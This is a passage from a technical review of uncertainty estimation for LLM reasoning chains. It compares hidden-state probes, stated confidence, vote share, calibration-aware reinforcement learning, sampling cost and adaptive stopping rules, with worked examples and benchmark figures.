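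A classifier can also use features of the text instead of hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3 reasoning models solving hard mathematics problems. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier that used eleven text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 at 4 billion and 0.77 at 8 billion.

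Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built the most demanding baseline, which combined the question, the response, token probabilities and agreement between samples. They tested two non-reasoning models on cybersecurity questions. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall the identifiers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.944, but adding it to the baseline raised the AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991. On multiple-choice questions, adding the probe raised the AUROC by 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B when the baseline included the full response.

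*ROM* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Hidden states from Qwen3-8B distinguished correct from incorrect solution endings, while a classifier based on the words was close to guessing. But a word-based classifier can miss information in the text. In Kirin's first set, a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.770, while a simple word-based classifier reached only 0.641.

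### Two answers to the same question

AUROC normally compares answers to different questions, so a probe can do well by recognizing hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of chains right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A probe that scores every chain 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. But it gives all chains for the same question the same score, so it can't help choose between them.

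A stricter test pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the right one scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. On Kirin's second set of logic puzzles, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval: 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's scores therefore reflect something besides the difficulty of the question.

The signal the probe detected was largely visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words scored 75% on the same pairs. The signal also seems to be related to how soon a chain states its answer. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong chain stated its answer first, and 52% otherwise. On GSM8K the probe ranked only 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval that includes the 50% expected from guessing. A test on a sister model was also inconclusive.

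Probes are of limited use for picking the best chain. Kirin used a probe on complete answers to choose one of four chains for each of 39 questions where the chains gave both right and wrong answers. The probe picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from a random choice. A rule based on a chain's length and whether it had finished properly picked a right answer 35 times, mainly by avoiding chains with no usable answer.

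### Finding the step where a chain goes wrong

A warning would be more useful if it showed where the mistake was. To label where mistakes happened, Subhnil and colleagues took wrong chains, restarted the model from many points along each one, and counted how often the continuations reached the right answer. Some chains were for problems the model couldn't solve even from the start. Others were near misses, where the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. In the rest, the model had a realistic chance of success until one step, after which at most 10% of continuations from any point were right.

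The probe trained on final answers missed many of these failures. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the chains ruined by one step, compared with 47% of near misses, possibly because a chain can look orderly after a fatal mistake if the later steps are consistent with it. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, used the same hidden states but ranked near misses above chains ruined by one step. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the training target may not be the only cause.

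Finding the fatal step was harder still. These steps tend to come late: the median is 70% of the way through the chain for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that always places the step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length. On 2,289 new chains from the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs. An average of the probes from five runs did beat it in one of two training setups.

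The hidden states may still contain the step's location. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, and for about half the chains, the state saved for the final step came from an earlier step. For now, restarting the model from several points is a more direct way to find the step, though it takes far more compute.

### Probes and wrong consensus

Probes have their clearest advantage when the chains agree on a wrong answer, because probes don't depend on disagreement between chains. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79 for a probe on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats in every sample, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy. A probe trained on TriviaQA instead scored 0.73. The same kind of probe reached 0.92 on errors that varied between samples.

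The advantage may be smaller in practice. Tan and colleagues trained these probes on data in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error. Ordinary training data would also include wrong answers that vary across samples, and a probe could lower its loss mainly by learning to catch the easier kind.

To improve on this, they added a second model. The cross-model probe gives the question and the first model's answer to another model, reads that model's hidden states, and scores them with a separate probe. The final error score is

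score = (1 − λ) · (own probe's score) + λ · (second model's probe's score)

where a validation set determines λ, between 0 and 1. With Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Over four models and two datasets, the gain on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.015 to 0.082.

The second model's size mattered most. Tan and colleagues tried four second models on self-consistent errors from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

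| Second model | λ | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the first model's hidden states contributed nothing. This may be because a larger model is more likely to know the answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's own answers were right. If the second model is that much stronger, it may be better to let it answer the question.

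However, setting λ to 1 makes the score depend on the first model only through its text, so one can check a model behind an API by running its answers through an open-weight model. These tests used short factual answers, and the gains may not carry over to long mathematical chains.

### When to train a probe

A probe makes the most sense when there is time to sample only one chain, when a warning has to come before the chain ends, or when the main worry is that several chains will agree on a wrong answer. Once trained, it takes almost no compute to run.

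Training a probe requires open weights and labelled questions, though semantic entropy probes don't need the labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used up to 1,000 training questions per dataset, while Luo and colleagues used 100 from GSM8K and 15 from MATH-500. A probe also usually works only on the model it was trained on, because another model's hidden states have a different length or meaning. But Kirin found that probes trained to rank finished answers kept almost all their accuracy on closely related versions of the model without retraining. When Kirin used such probes to judge the model's own sampled answers, however, they scored between 0.35 and 0.48 in a small test, no better than guessing. A new model or domain therefore requires new labelled examples, at least to check the old probe and usually to train another.

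Sampling is the safer choice when there is enough compute to run several chains and the questions vary a lot. Vote share needs no training, and a system that already has the votes may gain little from a probe. In Kirin's experiments, the early probe did not measurably improve a baseline that included agreement among four finished answers.

### Averaging scores over several chains

With several chains, one can score each with the probe and average the scores. The average should include only chains that reach the answer being evaluated. If that answer is 204, a high score for a chain that ends in 212 is evidence against it. A probe that uses only the hidden states from the question gives every chain the same score, so averaging has no effect.

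Suppose a probe gives these scores to the nine finished chains from the earlier example:

| Answer | Probe scores | Average | Sum | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.70 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 212 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 198 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The average score for 204 estimates how good its chains look. Its share of the total score is a vote weighted by the probe, which gives 0.76 instead of the 0.67 from an unweighted vote. Neither figure is automatically a probability. Because the probe scored each chain separately, the averages for the three answers add up to 1.5, although at most one answer can be right. Either figure needs calibrating on labelled questions with the same number of chains per question.

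It would be a mistake to treat the six scores as independent evidence. If each chain for 204 independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all six were wrong would be 0.07%. But they all give the same answer, so they are either all right or all wrong. The errors in their scores are also related. If these errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average of n scores has an error variance of

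σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.6 and n = 6, the variance of the average is 0.67σ², so averaging removes only a third of the variance. Using more chains could not remove more than 40%.

The spread of the scores may also be worth keeping. Luo and colleagues scored several sampled questions at the same point in a solution and found that accuracy was lower when the scores covered a wider range.

Probe scores are most useful when the vote is unanimous, because the votes then can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but unanimous wrong answers can be rare. In Kirin's data, 1,855 answers agreed with every other usable answer to the same question, and only 36 of them were wrong. The early probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on these answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged a tenth of the right answers would catch about 28%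 of the wrong ones. A reviewer would then have to read about 190 answers to find ten errors.

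## Adding the model's stated confidence and combining signals

Stated confidence can be obtained from the model's text alone. The prompt asks for a number along with the answer, so each chain gives a vote and an estimate of how likely that vote is to be right. Reasoning models tend to give high numbers even when they are wrong, so the raw number is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. It can still be used to rank answers, and it contains some information that the vote count doesn't.

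### Asking for the number and averaging it

Del and colleagues ask the model to end each chain with two lines in a fixed format, one for the answer and one for a confidence from 1 to 100. Their main prompt tells the model to treat its answer as final, not to solve the problem again, and to base the number on how much doubt it expressed. The prompt also describes five points on the scale, from a random guess at 1 to complete certainty at 100. A program then divides the number by 100.

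With several chains, they average the stated confidence over the chains that reached the plurality answer. In the ten-chain example, suppose the six chains that end in 204 state 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, which average 0.85. The two chains that end in 212 are left out, even if they state 0.95 and 0.90, because confidence in 212 doesn't support 204.

This average doesn't depend on how many chains disagree. It would still be 0.85 if all the finished chains had ended in 204 with similar numbers. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma describe a pattern from earlier work in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and, on the next run, a different answer with 95%. Only a comparison between the runs reveals the problem. Del and colleagues therefore combine the two signals:

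combined score = λ · vote share + (1 − λ) · average stated confidence

With λ = 0.5, the answer 204 gets a combined score of (0.67 + 0.85)/2 = 0.76. This score isn't a probability until it is calibrated on labelled questions. It also doesn't change which answer is chosen, unlike a vote weighted by confidence.

The wording of the request matters somewhat. Del and colleagues compared three versions: a plain request for a number, a request to judge the quality of the reasoning, and the request about expressed doubt. They tried each version within the original run and in a second pass over the finished chain. In mathematics, within the original run, the plain request had an AUROC of 0.732 and the request about doubt had 0.694. The best second pass reached 0.738, too small a gain to justify an extra run of the model. Differences in other subjects were mostly smaller, so a plain request is a reasonable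 default.

### What more reasoning does to stated confidence

When a model answers immediately, its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 270 questions from five sets covering factual recall and mathematics. They controlled the length of the chain by cutting it off at a token budget, or by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop early. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56 with no chain, 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with longer chains, about the same as semantic entropy from ten samples. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

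On mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to catch up with semantic entropy. When both methods used about 220 tokens, semantic entropy still had the higher overall AUROC, at 0.88 against 0.72. But its ten samples were short answers with no reasoning, and they were right on only 25% of the mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the single longer chain. The two AUROCs therefore describe different sets of answers, and mistakes a model makes without reasoning may be easier to detect.

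Podolak and Verma also gave the chains to GPT-4o-mini and measured its uncertainty about each chain's final answer. At 3,400 tokens, this uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its confidence and instead summarizes the alternatives it has written out. The claim about summarizing fits the evidence well. The claim that there is no hidden estimate is harder to accept, because semantic entropy probes can predict the spread of a model's answers from its hidden states before it writes anything, so a model may have the information without being able to report it.

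More reasoning can also make a model overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five question sets. The models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. Calibration changed little when the models were asked for step-by-step analysis, a confidence for each step, or five guesses with a confidence for each.

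Mei and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where the models mostly needed facts they didn't have, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error rose much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on those questions is zero by definition, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, which means the extra reasoning made o3-mini more confident in wrong answers.

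These results are compatible with those of Podolak and Verma, who measured ranking and started from no reasoning. Mei and colleagues measured calibration and started from a model that already reasoned. If deeper reasoning raised every stated confidence by five points, an overconfident model's calibration would get worse and its AUROC wouldn't change. It makes sense to let the model reason before it states its confidence, and to recalibrate whenever the effort setting changes.

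Reviewing the reasoning more critically sometimes improves calibration. When Mei and colleagues gave the chain to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

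Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two models in *CALIBER*. After ordinary training for correctness, the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics problems fell close to 0.5, the chance level. It dropped from 0.644 to 0.502 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.609 to 0.528 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

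The remedy is to include the number in the reward. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model that states confidence p earns 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

This is highest when p = q, so the best policy is to state the true chance. The expected reward is then q², so answers that are more likely to be right still get a higher expected reward. On factual questions, this training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 0.358 for every answer would also have removed the calibration error, but the Brier score would have been 0.23. The trained model must therefore state higher confidence, on average, for right answers than for wrong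 ones.

Finlay and colleagues train the model to state two numbers. Before reasoning, it predicts how often its attempts at the question will succeed. Afterwards, it predicts whether the answer it has just given is right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the second number had a calibration error of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806 on 1,000 mathematics problems. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report.

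Gains in ranking carried over to other subjects less reliably than gains in calibration. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.58. The 30-billion-parameter model improved on both measures, and its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731.

Models rarely state low confidence, which is one obstacle to this kind of training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three small models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model outputs, so a model that almost always outputs 0.95 gets little training on when 0.4 would be better. After Qwen3-8B was trained with a calibration reward, its calibration error fell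 but its AUROC did not rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 70% of the time, a right response gets a target of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35. The training data contain equal numbers of examples for each target value, so training covers the whole scale. Across five reinforcement learning methods and 16 benchmarks, the added round improved both calibration and ranking.

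A model can also be trained to state a probability that imitates what repeated sampling would show. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers per question, measured their spread, and used labelled examples to convert that spread to a probability of error. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, to state that probability after reasoning about its uncertainty. On trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 42.0% to 7.2% and the AUROC rose from 0.519 to 0.815. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, the calibration error was 3.15% and the AUROC was 0.667.

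This saves compute, because one run replaces many. But a confidence score that approximates the spread of samples probably adds less to a vote than one trained on correctness. Like a semantic entropy probe, it also can't be expected to detect when the samples agree on a wrong answer.

### Vote share and stated confidence together

Del and colleagues ran the most thorough test of combining the two signals in reasoning models, using models without any of this special training. They tested gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other STEM subjects, and six that they group as humanities, including law and business. Most questions were multiple choice.

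They drew ten chains per question. To estimate what a smaller number would give, they picked K of the ten at random for every question, computed each score and its AUROC, and repeated this many times. The table shows the averages over models and tasks:

| Subject and signal | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics, vote share | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
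| Mathematics, equal-weight sum | – | **0.842** | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| STEM, stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| STEM, vote share | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| STEM, equal-weight sum | – | **0.802** | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities, vote share | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities, equal-weight sum | – | **0.749** | 0.764 | 0.770 |

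(With one chain, the vote share is always 1, so the sum ranks answers exactly as stated confidence does.)

In all three groups, the sum from two chains had a higher average AUROC than either signal alone from eight. In mathematics it reached 0.842, compared with 0.814 for stated confidence and 0.794 for vote share at K = 8. The two-chain sum also scored higher on 14 of the 17 individual tasks, though usually by less than two points. The exceptions were AIME, GPQA Diamond and law.

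Nearly all of the sum's lead over eight-chain stated confidence in the mathematics average comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. On the other two mathematics tasks, which have over 1,300 questions each, the sum from two chains averages 0.816 and stated confidence from eight chains averages 0.812, so the sum roughly matches stated confidence with a quarter of the chains. The benefit of combining is clearer when K stays at two, where adding vote share to stated confidence raised the AUROC by 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 5.8 points on GSM8K.

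AIME also gives very unstable results for single models. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC of stated confidence after one chain was 0.576, with a standard deviation of 0.211. The standard deviations for the larger tasks are small, but they reflect only which chains the procedure drew, not the choice of questions. They also shrink as K approaches ten, partly because any two draws of eight chains from ten share at least six.

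The better signal differed between tasks. On GSM8K, Qwen3's vote share had an AUROC of only 0.597 at K = 8, because its chains often agreed when they were wrong. Stated confidence reached 0.777 there, and adding the vote raised the AUROC only to 0.780. In law, stated confidence never averaged an AUROC above 0.6, while vote share reached 0.668.

All three models have 8 to 30 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Del and colleagues suggest that the signals worked best in mathematics because reinforcement learning focuses on it, but they did not test this.

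### Why agreement looks weak at two chains

With two chains, the vote share is either 0.5 or 1. Suppose the chains agree on a fraction a of the questions where the returned answer is right, and on a fraction b of those where it is wrong. A right answer outranks a wrong one only if the first has agreement and the second doesn't. Pairs with the same vote share count half, so

AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

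If right answers agree 90% of the time and wrong ones 50%, the AUROC is 0.70, almost the same as the 0.706 that Del and colleagues measured in mathematics. Agreement is quite informative in this example, since disagreement is five times as common among wrong answers. But half of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ties, and each tie counts as only half a correct ranking, the same as guessing.

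A finer signal, such as stated confidence, can break those ties. In the example, agreement alone orders 45% of pairs correctly and 5% incorrectly, and leaves 50% tied. If stated confidence ranks 73% of the tied pairs correctly, about its overall AUROC in mathematics at K = 2, the total rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.82, close to the measured 0.842. This calculation assumes that confidence only settles ties, which is nearly true of an equal-weight sum. Disagreement lowers the sum by 0.25, so overturning it would take a gap of more than 0.5 in stated confidence. One of the two answers would need a stated confidence below 0.5, and models rarely state numbers that low.

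This also helps explain why the exact weights hardly matter. Del and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 1 and found nearly the same AUROC over a wide range, with a drop only at the ends, where one signal gets no weight. When one signal has two values and the other varies within a narrow band, many different weights rank the answers in almost the same order.

To break ties in the vote, stated confidence must carry information that the vote lacks. Del and colleagues checked this with Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two signals rank the same questions. The correlation was low with few chains and rose with the number of chains, K. It was also lower in mathematics than in the other subjects. Combining the signals helped most where the correlation was lower, at small K and in mathematics. Part of the rise in correlation is probably mechanical, since a two-valued score leaves many pairs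 tied and averaging more chains removes noise from both signals. Still, the signals kept some separate information even at K = 8, where their sum beat the better single signal by 3.7 to 7.0 points.

Models tend to state a few high numbers, which limits how finely stated confidence can distinguish answers. If a model only reports 85, 90, 95 or 100, many answers will tie after one chain. Averaging the stated confidence from two chains gives seven possible values, which is another reason the second chain helps so much.

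Sampling more chains also makes vote share more fine-grained, but long reasoning seems to weaken agreement as a signal for a different reason. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens, vote share was a much better signal at low effort. This fits their suggestion that one long chain can partly substitute for several.

### A six-signal score that did not transfer

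The six-signal score in which Althoubi found a negative weight for answer probability is a test of whether combining six signals works better than combining two. Its weights came from labelled MATH-500 answers. Agreement had the largest weight in every model, and the probe usually had the next largest.

The fitted score raised AUROC by an average of 0.0118 over agreement alone across the five benchmarks, but that average includes MATH-500, whose answers were used to fit the weights. On the other four benchmarks, the average change was −0.0003. AUROC fell for five of the eight models, by as much as 0.039 for Gemma-3-27B.

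Three of the four reasoning models gained 0.014 to 0.030 on the new benchmarks, and the fourth lost 0.017. All four non-reasoning models lost. With so few models, this difference may be chance, but it makes the overall average weaker evidence against combining signals for reasoning models.

Fitted weights also transferred badly between model families. A score fitted on Gemma-3 and applied to Olmo-3 had a calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3. The Gemma-3 score still ranked Olmo-3's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.837.

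Several differences could explain why Del and colleagues found large gains and Althoubi found none:

| | Del and colleagues | Althoubi |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Vote share and stated confidence | Six, without stated confidence |
| Weights | Equal, with no fitting | Fitted on MATH-500 |
| Chains | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| Main baseline | Each signal alone, including one-chain stated confidence | Agreement among eight chains |

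The choice of baseline explains some of the contrast. Del and colleagues' largest reported gain, 12.9 points in mathematics, is over stated confidence from a single chain, which is easier to beat than agreement among eight chains. But at K = 8, their sum still beat vote share by 9.0 points in mathematics, 6.5 in STEM and 5.7 in the humanities, so the number of chains and the baseline can't explain the whole contrast.

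The remaining possible explanations are the fitting and the choice of signals. Weights fitted on one mathematics benchmark can overfit to it, for example to how strongly length predicts errors there, while equal weights aren't fitted to any data. Stated confidence may also contain information that Althoubi's other five signals lack. Adding it to Althoubi's data with equal weights would help separate these explanations, but neither study ran that test. For now, the evidence supports a simple sum of two signals better than a fitted sum of many.

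### Which signals to add first

The order in which to add signals depends mainly on what the provider exposes. After the first two steps, a new signal should be included only if it raises the AUROC on labelled questions that resemble those the system will face and were not used to choose the weights.

1. **Text from one chain.** Ask for a plain confidence number after the answer. If the provider reports token counts, add chain length for open-ended mathematics.
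2. **Text from two or more chains.** Average the stated confidence over the chains that reached the plurality answer, and add the vote share with equal weight. For free-form answers, group by meaning before counting.
3. **Text from another model.** Use it to check at least some unanimous answers, since the first model's stated confidence may be high for right and wrong ones alike.
4. **Token probabilities.** Try trace confidence rather than the probability of the final answer, and compare it with length before adding it.
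5. **Hidden states and labelled answers.** Train a probe if wrong consensus is still the main problem, or if there is only time for one chain. Test it on unanimous answers separately.

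## Deciding how many chains to pay for

Several of these signals need more than one chain. For one question, the price of K chains is

cost = K × (T × output price + I × input price) + G

where T is the average number of tokens in a chain, I is the length of the prompt, and G is the cost of grouping the answers. T has to include reasoning that the provider hides, because providers typically bill it as output.

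Chain length varies a lot between models. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per problem from 11 open-weight models on AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. Their totals give averages of about 3,600 tokens per answer for gpt-oss-20b, 7,200 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 13,300 for MetaStone-S1-32B.

At illustrative prices of $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens, a 10,000-token chain costs $0.10 and ten cost $1.00. A 500-token prompt adds $0.001 per chain. Grouping the answers costs nothing if a program can match them. If a language model has to compare ten free-form answers, it must test 45 pairs in both directions, which adds about $0.04 at 200 tokens per test.

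With long chains, nearly all the money goes on generation, even though the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of K. Ciosek and colleagues count grouping among the main costs of semantic entropy, which is true for short answers. Generating ten answers of 50 tokens each would cost half a cent here, far less than comparing them.

### Money and delay

Ten chains cost ten times as much as one, but they can run in parallel, so the delay is only the time the longest chain takes. At 100 tokens per second, chains that average 10,000 tokens take 100 seconds on average. If their lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the longest of ten takes about 146 seconds on average, compared with 1,000 seconds for running all ten one after another.

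Large votes are expensive even when the delay is acceptable. Fu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% by drawing 511 extra chains per question. They report 100 million extra tokens in their introduction, but 277 million for the 30 questions in their detailed results, or about 18,000 tokens per chain. At $0.20 per million tokens, a more plausible price for such a small model, the extra chains would cost $1.84 per question. For a gain of 14 percentage points, they are worth paying for only if a wrong answer costs more than about $13.

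Most of the chains in a large vote may also be unnecessary. In one test, Fu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 and used DeepConf to drop the least confident chains before the vote. Raising the limit from 32 chains to 512 increased total token use from 12 million to 194 million, but accuracy fell from 87.5% to 86.4%.

### Stopping when the leader is clear

Easy questions need fewer chains than hard ones. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which decides after each chain whether to draw another:

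1. Draw a chain and add its answer to the count.
2. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up.
3. Compute the probability that the leader is the model's true favorite, meaning the answer it would give most often over unlimited runs.
4. Stop if this probability is above 0.95 or the number of chains has reached its limit. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Step 3 considers only the top two answers. Let θ be the leader's long-run share of the votes that go to either of them. If every value of θ is equally likely at the start, then after the votes θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the probability in step 3 is the part of that distribution above one half:

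P(θ > ½) = ∫ θ^v₁ (1 − θ)^v₂ dθ from ½ to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

When all the chains agree, this simplifies to 1 − 2^−(v₁ + 1).

| Votes for leader and runner-up | Probability that the leader is the favorite | Decision at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | Continue |
| 3, 0 | 0.94 | Continue |
| 4, 0 | 0.97 | Stop |
| 5, 1 | 0.94 | Continue |
| 6, 1 | 0.96 | Stop |
| 6, 2 | 0.91 | Continue |
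| 8, 2 | 0.97 | Stop |

The rule would therefore not have stopped sampling in the ten-chain example, where 204 led 212 by six votes to two, but two more votes for 204 would have been enough.

Drawing chains one at a time adds delay. But this rule can never stop before the fourth chain, so the first four can run in parallel without wasting any. Later chains can run in small batches, though this may draw a few more than necessary.

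Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models that predate reasoning models, usually with a limit of 40 samples. The rule used 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. It saved more samples with GPT-3.5-turbo, which needed 10.0 on average, than with the weaker Vicuna-13B, which needed 21.7. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses the same rule alongside a check for agreement between solutions in words and solutions written as programs.

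The savings are smaller for reasoning models on hard questions. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) compared the rule with a full vote of 32 chains, using three reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The rule saved 24% to 55% of the tokens in eight of the nine model-benchmark combinations and nothing in the ninth. Accuracy was the same in all six AIME comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, it changed by less than half a percentage point for two models but fell from 67.3% to 58.1% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

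Komiyama and colleagues use a similar rule that also allows for answers the model hasn't given yet. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, sampling an average of three chains per question was as accurate as always sampling ten, and sampling an average of about ten was as accurate as always sampling 100.

### A clear favorite can still be wrong

The 0.97 after four matching chains is the probability that this is the model's most common answer, not that it is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, there is a 66% chance that the first four chains all give that answer and the rule stops there. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-20b's most common answer is correct on 90.0% of AIME 2025 problems. Even with unlimited chains, a vote would therefore get three of the 30 problems wrong.

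The 0.97 is also less reliable for close questions, because it averages over all possible splits. Suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. Its first four chains agree 15.5% of the time, and in about one in six of those cases they agree on the less common answer.

### How early stopping biases the vote share

Stopping early can distort the chosen answer's vote share without changing the answer. For example, a model might answer a question with 204 with probability 0.7 and 212 with probability 0.3. One system always draws three chains. Another draws two and adds a third only if they differ. Both systems always return the same answer, because two matching votes are already a majority of three.

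| | Always three chains | Stop once two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of chains | 3 | 2.42 |
| Chance of returning 204 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Chance of a vote share of 1 | 37% | 58% |
| Average vote share | 0.79 | 0.86 |

With a fixed number of chains, picking the winner after the count already inflates its average share above 0.7. Early stopping inflates it further, because a run whose first two chains agree ends before a third can give a different answer, while a run whose first two disagree always gets the third. Early stopping even raises the average share of 204 to 0.73, although a fixed sample estimates that share without bias.

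The 0.95 rule has the same problem. On this question, the first four chains agree 25% of the time, and the rule then gives a vote share of 1. A question that the model answers the same way 99% of the time will usually get the same score. With 40 chains for each question, the two questions would be easy to tell apart.

One remedy is to compute the score from a fixed number of chains for every question, such as the first four, and use any later chains only to choose the answer. Another is to keep both v₁ and v₂ and calibrate the score on labelled questions, using the same stopping rule. A fixed sample is simpler when the main purpose is to estimate uncertainty, because stopping early saves chains partly by not measuring how strong the agreement is.

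### Deciding from the first chain

A system can also decide after a single chain whether it needs a vote. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) let the model finish one chain, then measure how the probabilities of the answer options change after each sentence. A small neural network uses these changes, along with token entropy, length and features of the wording such as hedges, to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The system accepts the answer if the estimate is above a threshold and otherwise samples more chains.

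One study trained a separate network for each of five models on medical exam questions, then used the networks on three other multiple-choice datasets after resetting only the threshold. Compared with always voting over ten chains, this method used 71.7% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 0.41 points lower. Compared with a vote that stops early, it used 36.6% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 0.31 points lower. Neither drop in accuracy is clearly different from zero.

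The method needs token probabilities, labelled training answers and 500 more labelled questions to set the threshold on each dataset. It also has to score every option after every sentence, and a count of generated tokens doesn't include that compute. For gpt-oss-20b, the average total was about 500 to 1,100 tokens per question, so the savings may be different for chains of 10,000 tokens or more. The answers it accepts have no vote share, so the network's estimate is the only confidence score available for all the questions.

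### Branching from a shared start

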